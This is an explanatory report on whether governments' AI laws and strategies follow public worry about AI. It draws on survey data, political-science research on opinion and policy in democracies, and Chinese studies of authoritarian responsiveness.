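# Do governments' AI priorities follow their publics' fears about AI?

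## What it means for AI policy to follow public concern

Governments make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, national strategies and public spending. Some put the technology's safety first, while others put economic growth, political control or strength against rival states first. Publics also differ in how much they worry about AI. Political scientists have long asked whether governments' priorities follow their publics' worries, and whether having to win elections makes a difference, but these questions are fairly new for AI.

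South Korea and the United States show why it is not obvious that AI policy follows public concern. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in the first half of 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans, the lowest share in the survey. Yet South Korea has had a general AI law in force since January 2026, and the United States has no federal equivalent. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that US lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but had no quick path to doing so. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November midterms was a weak measure on the electricity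 costs of AI. Both countries hold competitive elections, so if public worry produced AI laws, one would expect the United States to have the general law rather than South Korea.

### Concern, salience and priorities

Public concern here means the share of people who tell a survey that they are worried about AI. That share depends heavily on the question. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 61% of South Koreans did so, against 38% of Americans. If these people are counted with the mainly worried, the gap between the two countries shrinks from 34 points to 11. On these numbers, South Koreans look ambivalent rather than unconcerned.

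Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Someone can worry about AI and never think of it when voting. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separated an issue's importance from the size of the problem. The size of the problem is the distance between what a voter wants on the issue (S) and what they get (Q), or |S − Q|. The issue's importance is the weight, b, that the voter gives it, and the weights over all issues add up to 1. An "important problem" is the product of the two, b × |S − Q|.

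Suppose a voter sees a distance of 8 on AI and 3 on housing, but gives AI a weight of 0.1 and housing a weight of 0.4. Multiplying distance by weight gives AI a score of 0.8 and housing 1.2. When asked the standard survey question about the most important problem facing the nation, this voter will name housing, despite being much unhappier about AI. Answers to that question also change for reasons unrelated to the issue. A recession, for example, would push AI down the list without anybody caring less about it. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that the two wordings drew very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing.

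Wlezien argues that politicians have a selfish reason to heed public opinion on issues that are important to voters. If half a country is worried about AI but all of those people vote based on housing, the government can ignore their worries about AI without losing votes.

AI priorities are what a government puts first in its AI laws, strategies and spending. Having an AI law doesn't by itself show what those priorities are. South Korea's AI Basic Act combines industrial promotion with duties on safety and transparency. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American firms, notes that the ministry in charge stresses "minimum regulation" and is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes an attempt to limit social risks while fostering innovation. One could read such a law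 as a safety policy with help for industry attached, or as a growth policy with safeguards. The second reading makes the South Korean half of the puzzle less strange.

### Matching opinion and responding to it

Congruence is a match between policy and what most people want at a given time. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) define it similarly, as policy that reflects the will of the majority. Responsiveness is a change in policy caused by a change in what people want. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, also distinguish between a static comparison and a process over time.

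Researchers do not all use these terms the same way. Beyer and Hänni (2018), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, argue that separate research on congruence and responsiveness has left both the concepts and their measurement confused. Matsusaka (2026), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, uses "responsiveness" differently, to mean the correlation between how legislators vote and what their constituents think. He compares it with congruence on 4,192 roll-call votes and points out that in theory the two measures have no connection. For example, if every district has a worried majority but only members from the most worried districts vote for a safety bill, votes track opinion closely even though many members have voted against their own majority.

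Policy can also match public opinion without responding to it. Suppose the share of people in a country who are worried about AI rises from 40% to 60% over two years, and parliament then passes a safety law, with penalties, that most people want. If ministers acted because they read the polls and feared for their seats, the law was a response to opinion. But they may have wanted access to a neighbouring market that admits only safety-tested products, and would have passed the same law with worry at 20%, in which case the match is a coincidence. Or a hospital's AI system may have given a dozen patients fatal doses, and the news frightened voters and ministers alike, so that worry and the law share a cause but neither influenced the other. Or opinion may have followed the government, after the prime minister spent the two years making speeches about the dangers of AI. A single survey taken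 after the vote would look the same in all four cases. The law responded to opinion only if it would not have passed had worry stayed at 40%, and nobody can observe that directly.

Some agreement between a government and its public is not evidence that the public influenced the government. Scudder and Grillos, crediting Wlezien, note that citizens and representatives often want the same things to begin with, so the baseline for comparison cannot be zero agreement. They do not think it should be full agreement either, since a majority may want to oppress a minority.

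Even measuring congruence requires some choices. Louwerse and Andeweg describe representation as a chain that runs from voters through parties, legislatures and governments to policy, and mismatches become more likely further along the chain. Many members of a parliament may worry about AI, for example, while the government puts growth first. Researchers can compare positions (whether people and government both favour a given rule) or priorities (whether they think the same things matter most), and the results may differ. Similar averages can also hide differences in how opinions are spread. On abortion in the Netherlands in 1971, the voters of three religious parties averaged 3.76 on a seven-point scale and the parties' deputies averaged 3.57, but almost 45% of those voters stood at the two extremes and none of the deputies did.

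Governments can also appear responsive without changing policy. *Perceptions of policy responsiveness* (Hillen, Steiner and Landwehr, 2024) adopts an existing distinction between listening to the public, explaining decisions to it, and adapting policy to what it wants. Only adapting policy counts as responsiveness in this report. A government that runs a large public consultation on AI and then does what it had already planned has listened, and perhaps explained its decisions, but it has not adapted its policy.

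### Democracy and autocracy as a scale

In this report, a democracy is a country whose government can lose power in free and competitive elections, and an autocracy is one whose government cannot. Many countries fall between the two, and researchers usually classify them using one of three indices.

*Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of The Economist's publisher, scores 167 countries and territories out of 10 based on their electoral process and pluralism, functioning of government, political participation, political culture, and civil liberties. It classes countries above 8 as full democracies, those between 6 and 8 as flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 as hybrid regimes, and the rest as authoritarian (The Common Sense, *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, 2026).

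Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, the freedoms they need, checks on the executive and the rule of law. V-Dem also sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies (whose elections are not free and fair) and closed autocracies. The third index comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, then labels it free, partly free or not free.

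V-Dem and the EIU draw the line between democracy and autocracy in different places. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use V-Dem's data to count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but they acknowledge that 21 countries are so close to the line that the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. The EIU counts 80 full or flawed democracies and 87 hybrid or authoritarian regimes, according to Democracy Without Borders. It classes Thailand as a flawed democracy, while V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. V-Dem also classes India, whose parties contest national elections, as an electoral autocracy, and India is so large that its classification can shift the result of any comparison that weights countries by population.

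It also matters which year a democracy index covers and what it measures. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index between 2024 and 2025, while South Korea improved significantly. The United States lost only 0.2 points on the EIU's scale, to 7.65, and the EIU still classes it as a flawed democracy. Nord and colleagues attribute the V-Dem decline to weaker checks on the president, weaker civil rights and less freedom of expression, and find that elections have been stable so far. V-Dem's separate index of electoral democracy is therefore better than the liberal one for testing whether elections make governments follow concern about AI.

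The EIU's score rises when people have more confidence in their government. Denmark climbed from seventh to third in 2025 largely for that reason. Pew found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI also tend to trust their own country to regulate it. A correlation between EIU scores and worry about AI could therefore partly reflect a link between confidence in government and trust in it to regulate AI.

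### Rival expectations

The most familiar reason to expect policy to follow public concern is that politicians who ignore voters on an issue that sways votes may be voted out. Rising worry should therefore change AI policy in democracies, especially when AI is salient, and have much less effect in autocracies. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Leemann and Wasserfallen quote, assumed that a key characteristic of democracy is "the continuing responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens". One model of this responsiveness, the thermostatic model, adds that the public asks for less further change once policy has moved its way.

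Autocrats may have their own reason to follow public concern, because they fear unrest, which can topple even a government that cannot lose an election. In September 2025, Nepal's ban on 26 social media platforms set off a youth uprising that led to a change of government. Nepal is an imperfect example, since the EIU classes it as a hybrid regime and anger over corruption was an underlying cause, but a ruler elsewhere could fairly conclude that technology policy can trigger mass protests. If fear of unrest is what moves autocracies, they should respond to worries that are likely to cause protests, such as lost jobs, and neglect vaguer unease.

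Another view gives the public little role. Governments everywhere want AI firms and the investment they bring, and they fear falling behind rival states in a technology with military uses. On this view, a country's AI priorities would depend on the size of its AI industry and its position among rival states, regardless of public opinion or the type of regime. A milder version holds that governments follow some citizens more than others. Hillen and colleagues cite several studies in which policy favours the preferences of the socioeconomically privileged.

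Influence may instead run from government to public. Leaders who praise AI may calm people, and leaders who warn about it may alarm them. In March 2025, with a Republican in the White House, Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents. This gap is consistent with people taking cues from whoever governs, but it measures trust rather than worry, and Republicans may have had other reasons for their trust.

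Several of these can be true at once, even within one country. A government might follow voters on AI and children while following industry on computer chips.

### What a convincing test needs

No study has yet decisively tested these expectations for AI across many countries, and the first obstacle is the opinion data. A test needs surveys that put the same question to similar samples in many countries over many years. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew of no comprehensive long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States and of only limited efforts elsewhere, the best of them in Germany and Britain. They report that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, a change that a single survey, such as Pew's in 2025, cannot show.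 A study of responsiveness would need to examine what the US government did after that rise.

Comparing countries is no easier. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that findings from North America and Europe may not carry over to other regions. Pew interviewed South Koreans by telephone, Indians face to face and Americans online or by telephone, and people may admit to worry more readily in some of these settings than in others. None of Pew's 25 countries is a closed autocracy, so its data cannot show what happens under that kind of government.

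Policy also has to be measured the same way in every country. Counting national laws would rank South Korea above the United States, but it would miss South Korea's deferred fines and the AI laws of American states. A fair measure has to separate binding rules from voluntary commitments, record whether anyone enforces the rules, and compare these with what the government spends on promoting AI. Asking citizens whether their government responds to them can't replace this measure. Hillen and colleagues studied almost 50,000 people under 51 cabinets in 28 European democracies and found that people consistently judged a government more responsive when its positions were close to their own. The government's distance from the median citizen affected these judgments on the general left–right scale but had no significant effect on the specific issues studied.

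The order of events also matters. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 after a preparation period that the Stimson Center puts at nearly 13 months, which dates its passage to the end of December 2024. Pew began its interviews outside the United States on 8 January 2025, so the low concern it measured in South Korea cannot explain the law. The law might explain a little of the low concern, though it seems unlikely to have reassured many people before it took effect.

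National income is the most troublesome of the other differences between countries. Across Pew's countries, income per head and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI have a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Rich countries are also more likely to be democracies and to have AI firms to protect, so a raw link between democracy and worry, or between worry and regulation, might reflect only wealth. Researchers can compare countries of similar income, but 25 countries are too few to separate four or five rival causes this way. They can also follow one country as its opinion changes and its income barely does, but this requires asking the same questions over many years. Political scientists have such data for older issues. Wlezien, for example, used Gallup polls from 1945 to 2000 to study how opinion and defence spending moved together.

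## Democracies: studies of opinion and policy on other issues

Political scientists have spent decades comparing opinion with policy on issues such as defence, welfare and abortion. Almost none of this work concerns AI, but it gives some idea of how closely AI policy is likely to follow opinion in a democracy.

Public opinion can affect policy in two ways. Voters can replace politicians who disagree with them, or politicians can change their positions to avoid being replaced. Suppose support for a smoking ban in bars rises from 40% to 65%. The government might lose the next election to a party that favours a ban and then passes it. Alternatively, the existing ministers might read the polls, pass the ban themselves and stay in office. Election results don't show this second kind of influence, so a government that keeps winning may be one that follows public opinion closely.

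Replacing politicians is a blunt way to change any one policy, because a single vote covers hundreds of issues. A party that wins because of housing also brings in its AI policy, even if its voters didn't know about it. Politicians who adjust to public opinion can deal with issues one at a time, but they have to notice what people want and believe that ignoring it would hurt them politically. In a 1995 study of the United States, James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson concluded that public opinion affected policy both by changing who was elected and by leading politicians to adjust.

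### The thermostatic model

Pollsters seldom ask people how much policy they want, since hardly anyone could name the right size for a defence budget. The standard American question is whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount. Wlezien built the thermostatic model around answers of this kind and developed it further with Stuart Soroka. In its simplest form it has two equations:

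R(t) = P*(t) − P(t)

P(t) − P(t−1) = g × R(t−1)

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R, the relative preference, is how much more or less it wants than it has. In the second equation, the change in policy in one period depends on the relative preference in the period before, and g is the share of the gap the government closes. When researchers fit the model to data, they add other influences, such as which party is in power.

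Suppose the strictness of a country's AI rules is measured from 0 to 100. The public wants 70 and current policy is at 40, so the public's relative preference is the gap of 30. If the government closes a third of the remaining gap each round, policy rises to 50 and then 56.7, while the gap shrinks to 20 and then 13.3. After five rounds, policy is at about 66 and the gap is only about 4. The public wanted 70 throughout, but a pollster who asked only whether the government should do more would see demand shrink, and might well report that people were losing interest in AI safety.

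The model works only if the government responds to the public and the public notices what the government does. If the government ignores the public, g is zero and the public keeps asking for 30. If the government acts but nobody notices, the public still asks for 30, and policy rises by 10 points a round until it overshoots what people want.

Soroka and Wlezien (2012) report in *Policy Representation* that publics react to policy changes in many areas and several countries. They argue that this reaction gives politicians the information and incentive to represent people. Americans tend to want less spending on defence, health or welfare after it rises, and more after it falls. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, they said that television and newspapers usually give people a good cumulative signal of where policy is heading.

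The direction of the reaction also helps show whether governments lead opinion. If leaders mostly persuaded people to like their policies, more of a policy should make the public want still more of it. The public usually wants less, which makes it less likely that persuasion explains most of the match between opinion and policy, though leaders may still persuade some people.

Under this model, comparisons between countries can also mislead. Suppose people in one country want a regulation level of 70 and have 65, while people in another want 50 and have 20. The second public asks for six times as much further regulation as the first, although it wants less regulation overall. A researcher who compared demand for more AI rules with the rules in force could find that the most demanding publics have the weakest rules, and conclude that governments ignore their publics, even if every government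 was responding. Pew's question about concern doesn't measure relative preference either, because a person can be worried about AI and still think the rules are strict enough. Questions about whether government should "do more" also usually leave out the tradeoffs, and people who say yes might answer differently if they had to accept higher taxes or slower growth in return.

### Specific policies in Europe

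Budgets suit the thermostatic model because they go up and down every year. Much AI policy is instead a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to require safety tests. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018) studied policies of this kind in *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, using 20 questions from cross-national surveys between 1998 and 2013. The questions covered measures such as smoking bans in bars, adoption by same-sex couples and troops in Afghanistan. They checked whether each policy was in place in up to 31 European democracies at the time of the survey.

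Popular policies were more likely to be in place, and policy matched the majority's view in 63% of cases. About half would match by chance, so the link is real but not tight. The figure varied by issue. Policy matched the majority in every country on troops in Afghanistan, but in only 7% of countries on alcohol warning labels aimed at drivers and pregnant women. It also varied by country, from 41% in Italy and Poland to 100% in Iceland (where there were few issues to count), but Rasmussen and colleagues found no systematic pattern in those differences. Whether a country had proportional representation, a president, a federal system or membership of the European Union made no difference. The only institution that did was a second chamber of parliament, with a predicted chance of a match of 57% in countries with two chambers and 69% in countries with one.

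These results describe how well policy matches opinion (congruence), not whether governments change policy in response to opinion (responsiveness). Rasmussen and colleagues measured opinion and policy at the same time, so some publics may have got used to the laws they already had. Because all 31 countries are democracies, the study also can't show how much of the match is due to elections. That would require asking the same 20 questions in autocracies.

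Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, partly addressed the timing problem by checking policy five years after each survey. They covered about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries from 1978 to 2017, using answers from about two million people. For each proposal, they calculated the share of each income group that got the outcome it wanted. If 70% of the rich favoured a change, the rich scored 70% if it happened and 30% if it didn't. The average score was 53.7% for the poorest fifth, 55.1% for the middle three-fifths and 57.1% for the richest fifth.

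The rich have a small but persistent advantage, which appears in 92% of the years studied. Part of it may come from inertia, since rich people were slightly less keen on change and benefit when governments leave things alone. The ranking depends on the measure. When Persson and Sundell instead counted how often the majority of each group got its way, the middle group did best, with 51% against 48% for the rich and 40% for the poor. Their tests found no support for four popular explanations of the gap between rich and poor: economic inequality, lax campaign finance rules, weak unions and low voter turnout.

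A government can also follow opinion and still give people consistently less of something than they want. In *Responsiveness and models of representation*, Persson and Sundell (2022) sorted proposals from 43 countries by political content and found that in most countries policy was more economically conservative and more culturally liberal than the public preferred. In their 2021 draft, *Responsiveness gaps*, they estimated that a left-wing economic proposal with 70% support had about a 53% chance of being in force five years later, compared with about 70% for a culturally liberal proposal with the same support. In both groups, proposals with more support were more likely to be in force, so policy did follow opinion to some extent.

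The preferences of the rich don't fully explain this pattern. The draft's estimates show policy going further than even the richest fifth wanted on cultural questions, especially immigration. Cost doesn't explain it either, because the shortfall in left-wing policy was largest among proposals with no obvious effect on the budget, such as giving employees equal representation on company boards. Persson and Sundell suggest that politicians' own views or international commitments may be responsible. For example, limits on imports are popular in most countries, but trade agreements and EU membership make them hard to impose. A government that wanted strict AI rules might face similar constraints.

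It is hard to say whether this bias would work for or against AI rules. Persson and Sundell coded regulation of business as left-wing, which would put binding duties on AI firms among the policies that governments undersupply. But they also found that majorities tended to favour less regulation of business in general. People may tell pollsters they dislike regulation in the abstract and still want AI companies controlled.

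### The dispute over average Americans

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion about the United States in 2014. They wrote that "average citizens and mass-based interest groups have little or no independent influence" on government policy, while economic elites and business groups have a good deal. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether US AI policy follows public concern, except perhaps the concern of the well-off.

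The claim rests on Gilens's dataset of 1,779 policies proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, it includes estimates of support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and records whether the proposal took effect within four years. Policy tended to match the preferences of all three groups, but it could have done so even if politicians listened only to the rich, because the groups mostly agree with one another (support at the 50th and 90th percentiles has a correlation of 0.94). Gilens therefore looked separately at proposals on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these, a proposal's chances of taking effect rose with support among the rich and had almost no relation to support among the poor or the middle.

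Early critics replied that if the groups agree so often, the gap in influence can't make much difference. Gilens called this "democracy by coincidence", since people who get their way only because richer people want the same thing have no power of their own. In this report's terms, he accepted that policy was congruent with these people's opinions but denied that it was responsive to them.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticizes the method itself. He argues that looking only at proposals on which groups disagree produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. In an invented example, proposals that the rich like more than the poor do have a 40% chance of becoming law when 20% of the poor support them, and a 55% chance when 50% do. Proposals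 that the rich like less than the poor do have a 25% chance when 50% of the poor support them, and a 40% chance when 80% do. Within each set, more support from the poor helps. But if the sets are of equal size, pooling them gives a 40% chance at every level of support, and the poor seem to have no influence.

To test whether this could explain the real results, Enns simulated data in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence, then analysed it as Gilens had. The method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens found in the real data. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. In their article, Gilens and Page used a different method, which compares all the income groups at once across all the proposals. Enns argues that their results depend on an uncheckable assumption about errors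 in the survey data.

That doesn't prove that average Americans have as much influence as rich ones. Enns also simulated politicians who listened only to the rich or only to the poor, and his corrected method still made both groups look influential. He concludes that these data can't show which income group policy follows. He does find that policy followed the public as a whole about as strongly as it followed business groups.

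The rich may still have another kind of advantage. At any given level of support, proposals that they like more than the poor do are more likely to become law. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated …"?*, Gelman (2026) suggested to Enns that this sounds close to what most people already believed about the influence of the rich. Enns answered that it isn't clearly an advantage. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. A higher chance of passing that cut hardly benefits the affluent, since 83% of them didn't support it. This argument holds for unpopular proposals, but a higher chance of passing does look like an advantage when most of the affluent want the proposal.

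So the claim that average citizens have almost no influence now looks unsupported, but the weaker claim that the rich do somewhat better remains plausible and fits the small gap in Europe. *Unequal responsiveness and government partisanship in northwest Europe* reports that studies using Gilens's design found a similar tilt toward the rich in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Enns's criticism applies to the studies that looked only at disagreements between groups, but not to the 30-country averages, which include every proposal. None of these studies can measure the influence of the very rich. An American family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The founders of AI companies are much richer, and ordinary surveys reach too few people like them to measure their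 influence.

### Elections and salience

There is only weak evidence that governments follow public opinion more closely when an election is near or closely contested, though one would expect this if elections keep policy in line with opinion. Researchers have mostly looked for the effect indirectly, by comparing electoral systems. For example, single-party governments should be more responsive than coalitions because voters can more easily blame them. Wlezien and Soroka found a weaker link between opinion and spending under proportional representation, which tends to produce coalitions. But Sara Hobolt and Robert Klemmensen found that the Danish government, elected by proportional representation, followed opinion more closely than the British one. Rasmussen and colleagues compared 31 countries and found no difference between electoral systems.

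Where each district elects one member, close elections may also lead parties to focus on pleasing voters in a few marginal districts, whose views may differ from the country's. Voters seldom punish American state legislators for their records, yet state policy still tends to follow public opinion. One explanation is that legislators respond to the threat of losing, even if voters rarely carry it out. If so, having elections at all could matter much more than how close they are, but studies confined to democracies can't settle that.

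The evidence that salience matters is stronger. Rasmussen and colleagues measured salience by how much of the Financial Times's European coverage dealt with each issue, and found that policy was more likely to match majority opinion on issues with more coverage. It is less clear whether coverage also strengthens the effect of each extra point of public support. They found that it did when they coded policies simply as in place or not, but not in their main analysis, which allowed for policies partly in place.

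*Quiet Politics and Business Power*, by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, is the best-known account of why salience matters. It argues that business usually prevails on issues that voters ignore. Its main case is the law on corporate takeovers, which few people follow but company managers care about intensely. Managers have lobbyists and know the subject better than ministers do, and politicians gain no votes by opposing them. Once the public starts paying attention, as it has with executive pay, politicians can win votes by opposing managers, and business can no longer rely on its expertise to prevail.

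Culpepper's argument can hold even when business and the public agree. Interest groups often want what most people want, and then policy will match opinion even on an obscure issue. But the argument implies that the match is fragile, because nothing would bring policy back in line with public opinion if business changed its mind. Even prominent issues get less attention after a law is passed. Newspapers cover the vote, but few people watch officials and specialists work out the detailed rules.

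### What to expect when a technical issue becomes salient

AI policy is technical, and until recently few voters gave it much thought. These findings suggest that as long as voters pay it little attention, a government's AI priorities will depend mostly on industry, officials and foreign rivals, even if surveys show that the public is worried. Policy will probably start to respond to that worry when AI begins to affect how people vote, or when politicians think it soon will.

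Even then, governments will probably move further on some parts of AI policy than on others. Anyone can have an opinion about chatbots that talk to children, but very few people have one about how a regulator should test a model for dangerous abilities, and those who give a pollster an answer may be guessing. Politicians are therefore likely to act on children's chatbots while testing rules remain in the quiet politics Culpepper describes, where companies have the advantage. A country could pass a popular AI law and still give the companies it covers a large say in what it requires.

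Policy is also likely to follow opinion slowly and incompletely. In the draft of the 43-country study, even policies with more than 80% support were in force five years later only about 68% of the time. A government that has done nothing a year after opinion shifts hasn't necessarily ignored its public, though slowness would be a weaker explanation after ten years.

If a government acts visibly, the thermostatic model implies that public demand for further AI rules should fall. The same might happen after a largely symbolic law if most people hear about it from headlines and overestimate what it does. Much may also depend on whether AI becomes a party issue, because *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* limits the thermostatic pattern to issues that divide the parties. On other issues, people don't expect a change of government to change policy, so they have nothing to react against. If one party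 came to stand for strict AI rules and its rival for growth, a change of government should move public demand away from the new government's position.

The European results also suggest that policy will match opinion more closely on some AI issues than on others, and that these differences may be larger than the differences between democracies. A single score for how well each country's AI policy matches public opinion would hide most of that variation. Researchers would learn more by asking the same questions in every country about issues such as facial recognition, children's chatbots and safety testing, and comparing the answers one issue at a time.

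## Autocracies: studies of how governments respond to public demands

Autocratic governments may do what people want for reasons besides fear of unrest. It can take fewer resources to resolve a group's grievance early than to repress the group later. Protest can also drive away investors and take up officials' time, so even those who feel secure would rather avoid it.

Pressure to respond can also come from officials' superiors. People who complain to an autocratic government mostly deal with local officials, whose careers depend on those superiors. The superiors can't watch every county, so they may use complaints to find out which subordinates are performing badly. A county leader might then answer complaints to protect their chances of promotion, without fearing the people who complain.

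Rulers also depend on supporters, such as party members or army officers, and may do more for them than for everyone else. They also need information that is hard to get. People in an autocracy have good reason to give surveys safe answers instead of their real opinions, which is called preference falsification. Subordinates aren't reliable either. Heurlin's *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* cites evidence that Chinese provincial officials are more likely to inflate growth figures when they might be promoted. A ruler who wants to know where discontent is building may therefore invite petitions and comments, and even tolerate some protests.

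Different people would benefit from each of these motives. A ruler who fears protest is likely to satisfy people who can organise, while one who rewards loyalty is likely to favour party members. Local officials who worry about their superiors will deal with whatever those superiors check. A ruler who mainly wants information is likely to take an interest even in complaints from people who pose no threat.

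### Requests to 2,103 Chinese counties

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested three of these motives by posting requests for help on Chinese county governments' online forums. They found forums on the websites of 2,227 of the 2,869 counties and posted a request on 2,103 of them. In each request, an invented man said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and had to support his sick mother and a son at school. He said his residential committee had told him that he wasn't eligible for Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households, and he asked the county to help his family get it.

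Chen and colleagues sent only this text to about a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, and added a line or two for the rest. In one version, the man wrote that people around him were in the same situation and that without help they would "try to figure out what we can do together". In another, he said he would have to report the problem to higher-level officials. In the third, he said he was a long-standing Communist Party member who had always followed the party's leadership. Because the versions were assigned at random, the added lines should explain any clear difference in how often counties replied.

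| Version of the request | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 32% | 21% |
| With threat of joint action | 42% | 32% |
| With threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% |
| With claim of party loyalty | 36% | 25% |

The threat of joint action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to tell superiors raised it by 8. The 4-point rise for party loyalty could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two threats could be too, so the experiment doesn't show that officials fear the public more than they fear their superiors.

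When the man hinted at joint action, 76% of the replies he received were posted publicly on the forum, compared with 66% for the basic request. The threat to tell superiors had no such effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that officials who face a group want to reassure all its members at once, while officials who face a complaint to their superiors want to solve the problem without publicizing it.

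Fear of protest is hard to separate from pressure from above. Protests can damage a Chinese official's career, so an official who responds to a threat of collective action may still be thinking mainly about superiors. The weak result for loyalty suggests that ordinary party membership doesn't count for much, but a party member with good connections would probably use them instead of posting on a public forum.

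Liang and three co-authors (2024) studied about a million messages to China's largest national petition platform and a local one in Wuhan. They found that complaints drew more of a response than other messages, even when they posed no direct threat to stability. This finding fits the idea that rulers want information, though superiors may simply tell officials to deal with complaints first.

Officials sometimes reply without trying to help. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025), based on interviews from 2022 to 2024, describes officials who often answer petitions for show, to satisfy their superiors. In the county experiment, some officials gave the man detailed advice on how to qualify for the benefit, but others only told him that his question wasn't specific enough. The man was fictitious, so the experiment couldn't show whether a threat would have got his family any money.

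### Whether officials want to listen

Officials have a strong incentive to say they listen to the public, so asking them directly is unlikely to produce honest answers. Meng, Pan and Yang (2017), in *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, tried to avoid this problem with a list experiment on 1,377 provincial and city leaders in China.

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total. Suppose researchers randomly split a sample of officials in half. They show the first half four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second half sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I let citizens' suggestions influence policy." If the first half agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.6, about 50% of officials must agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell which officials those are, so they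 have less reason to lie. However, the estimate is imprecise because answers to the harmless statements also vary from person to person.

Meng and colleagues used this method to study whether leaders were willing to use citizens' suggestions in policy. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, leaders were about equally open to suggestions made through formal institutions and over the internet. However, leaders who saw hostility between the state and citizens were less open to suggestions made over the internet, though just as open to those made through formal institutions.

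In the county experiment, by contrast, hostile messages got more replies than polite ones. The two findings could both hold if officials answer angry people to calm them down but take policy ideas only from people they consider cooperative. In that case, officials might often respond to online anger about AI with reassurance but rarely with policy.

### From replies to policy

A government can reply to one person with very little effort. Changing a policy takes more effort, and it is harder to show that public demand caused the change.

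Liu, Araral and Wu (2024), in *Policy responsiveness and its administrative organisation in China*, compared online petitions with government spending records. They concluded that Chinese governments respond to public demands, especially about the environment. The response was stronger when the department that handled petitions had more political authority and shared citizens' interests. Spending is better evidence of responsiveness than replies, but pollution may increase both petitions and spending, so governments might have spent the money even without the petitions.

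An experiment can rule out that explanation. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2024) randomly varied how citizens' appeals about Chinese firms that broke pollution standards reached regulators or the firms themselves. According to *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability*, an earlier version of the study, public appeals to regulators on social media reduced later violations by 60%, air pollution emissions by 12.4% and water pollution emissions by 3.8%. But the citizens were asking the government to enforce standards it had already chosen, and they might have had less success if they had asked for stricter ones.

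The closest parallel to national AI rules is China's 2008 consultation on health-care reform, in which the government published a plan, collected 27,899 online comments and then issued a revised draft. Kornreich (2019), in *Authoritarian responsiveness*, analysed a random 2% of the comments and found that they affected the revisions, after accounting for media coverage and what the bureaucracy wanted. The government appeared to respond more to the people who would carry out the reform than to other social groups. That may have improved the plan, but it looks more like taking expert advice than following public opinion.

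*Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,233 Chinese consultations on draft laws and rules between 2004 and 2020. Of the consultations for which the government reported the number of comments, more than half received seven or fewer. The government published a response to 49% of the consultations. Of the responses that took a position, 72% agreed with all or most of the comments.

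Some of the changes officials agreed to were very small. In Jiangsu province, one person proposed that a draft on education should promise to "steadily" advance reform of the admissions system. Officials agreed and changed the text to "actively and prudently". Balla and colleagues warn that such responses may be window dressing. Their sample probably also makes the government look more open than it is, because only 16 of the 58 government organisations they checked published both comments and responses. Central ministries, which matter more for national technology policy, took 42 days longer on average to respond than local governments, wrote shorter responses and agreed with comments less often.

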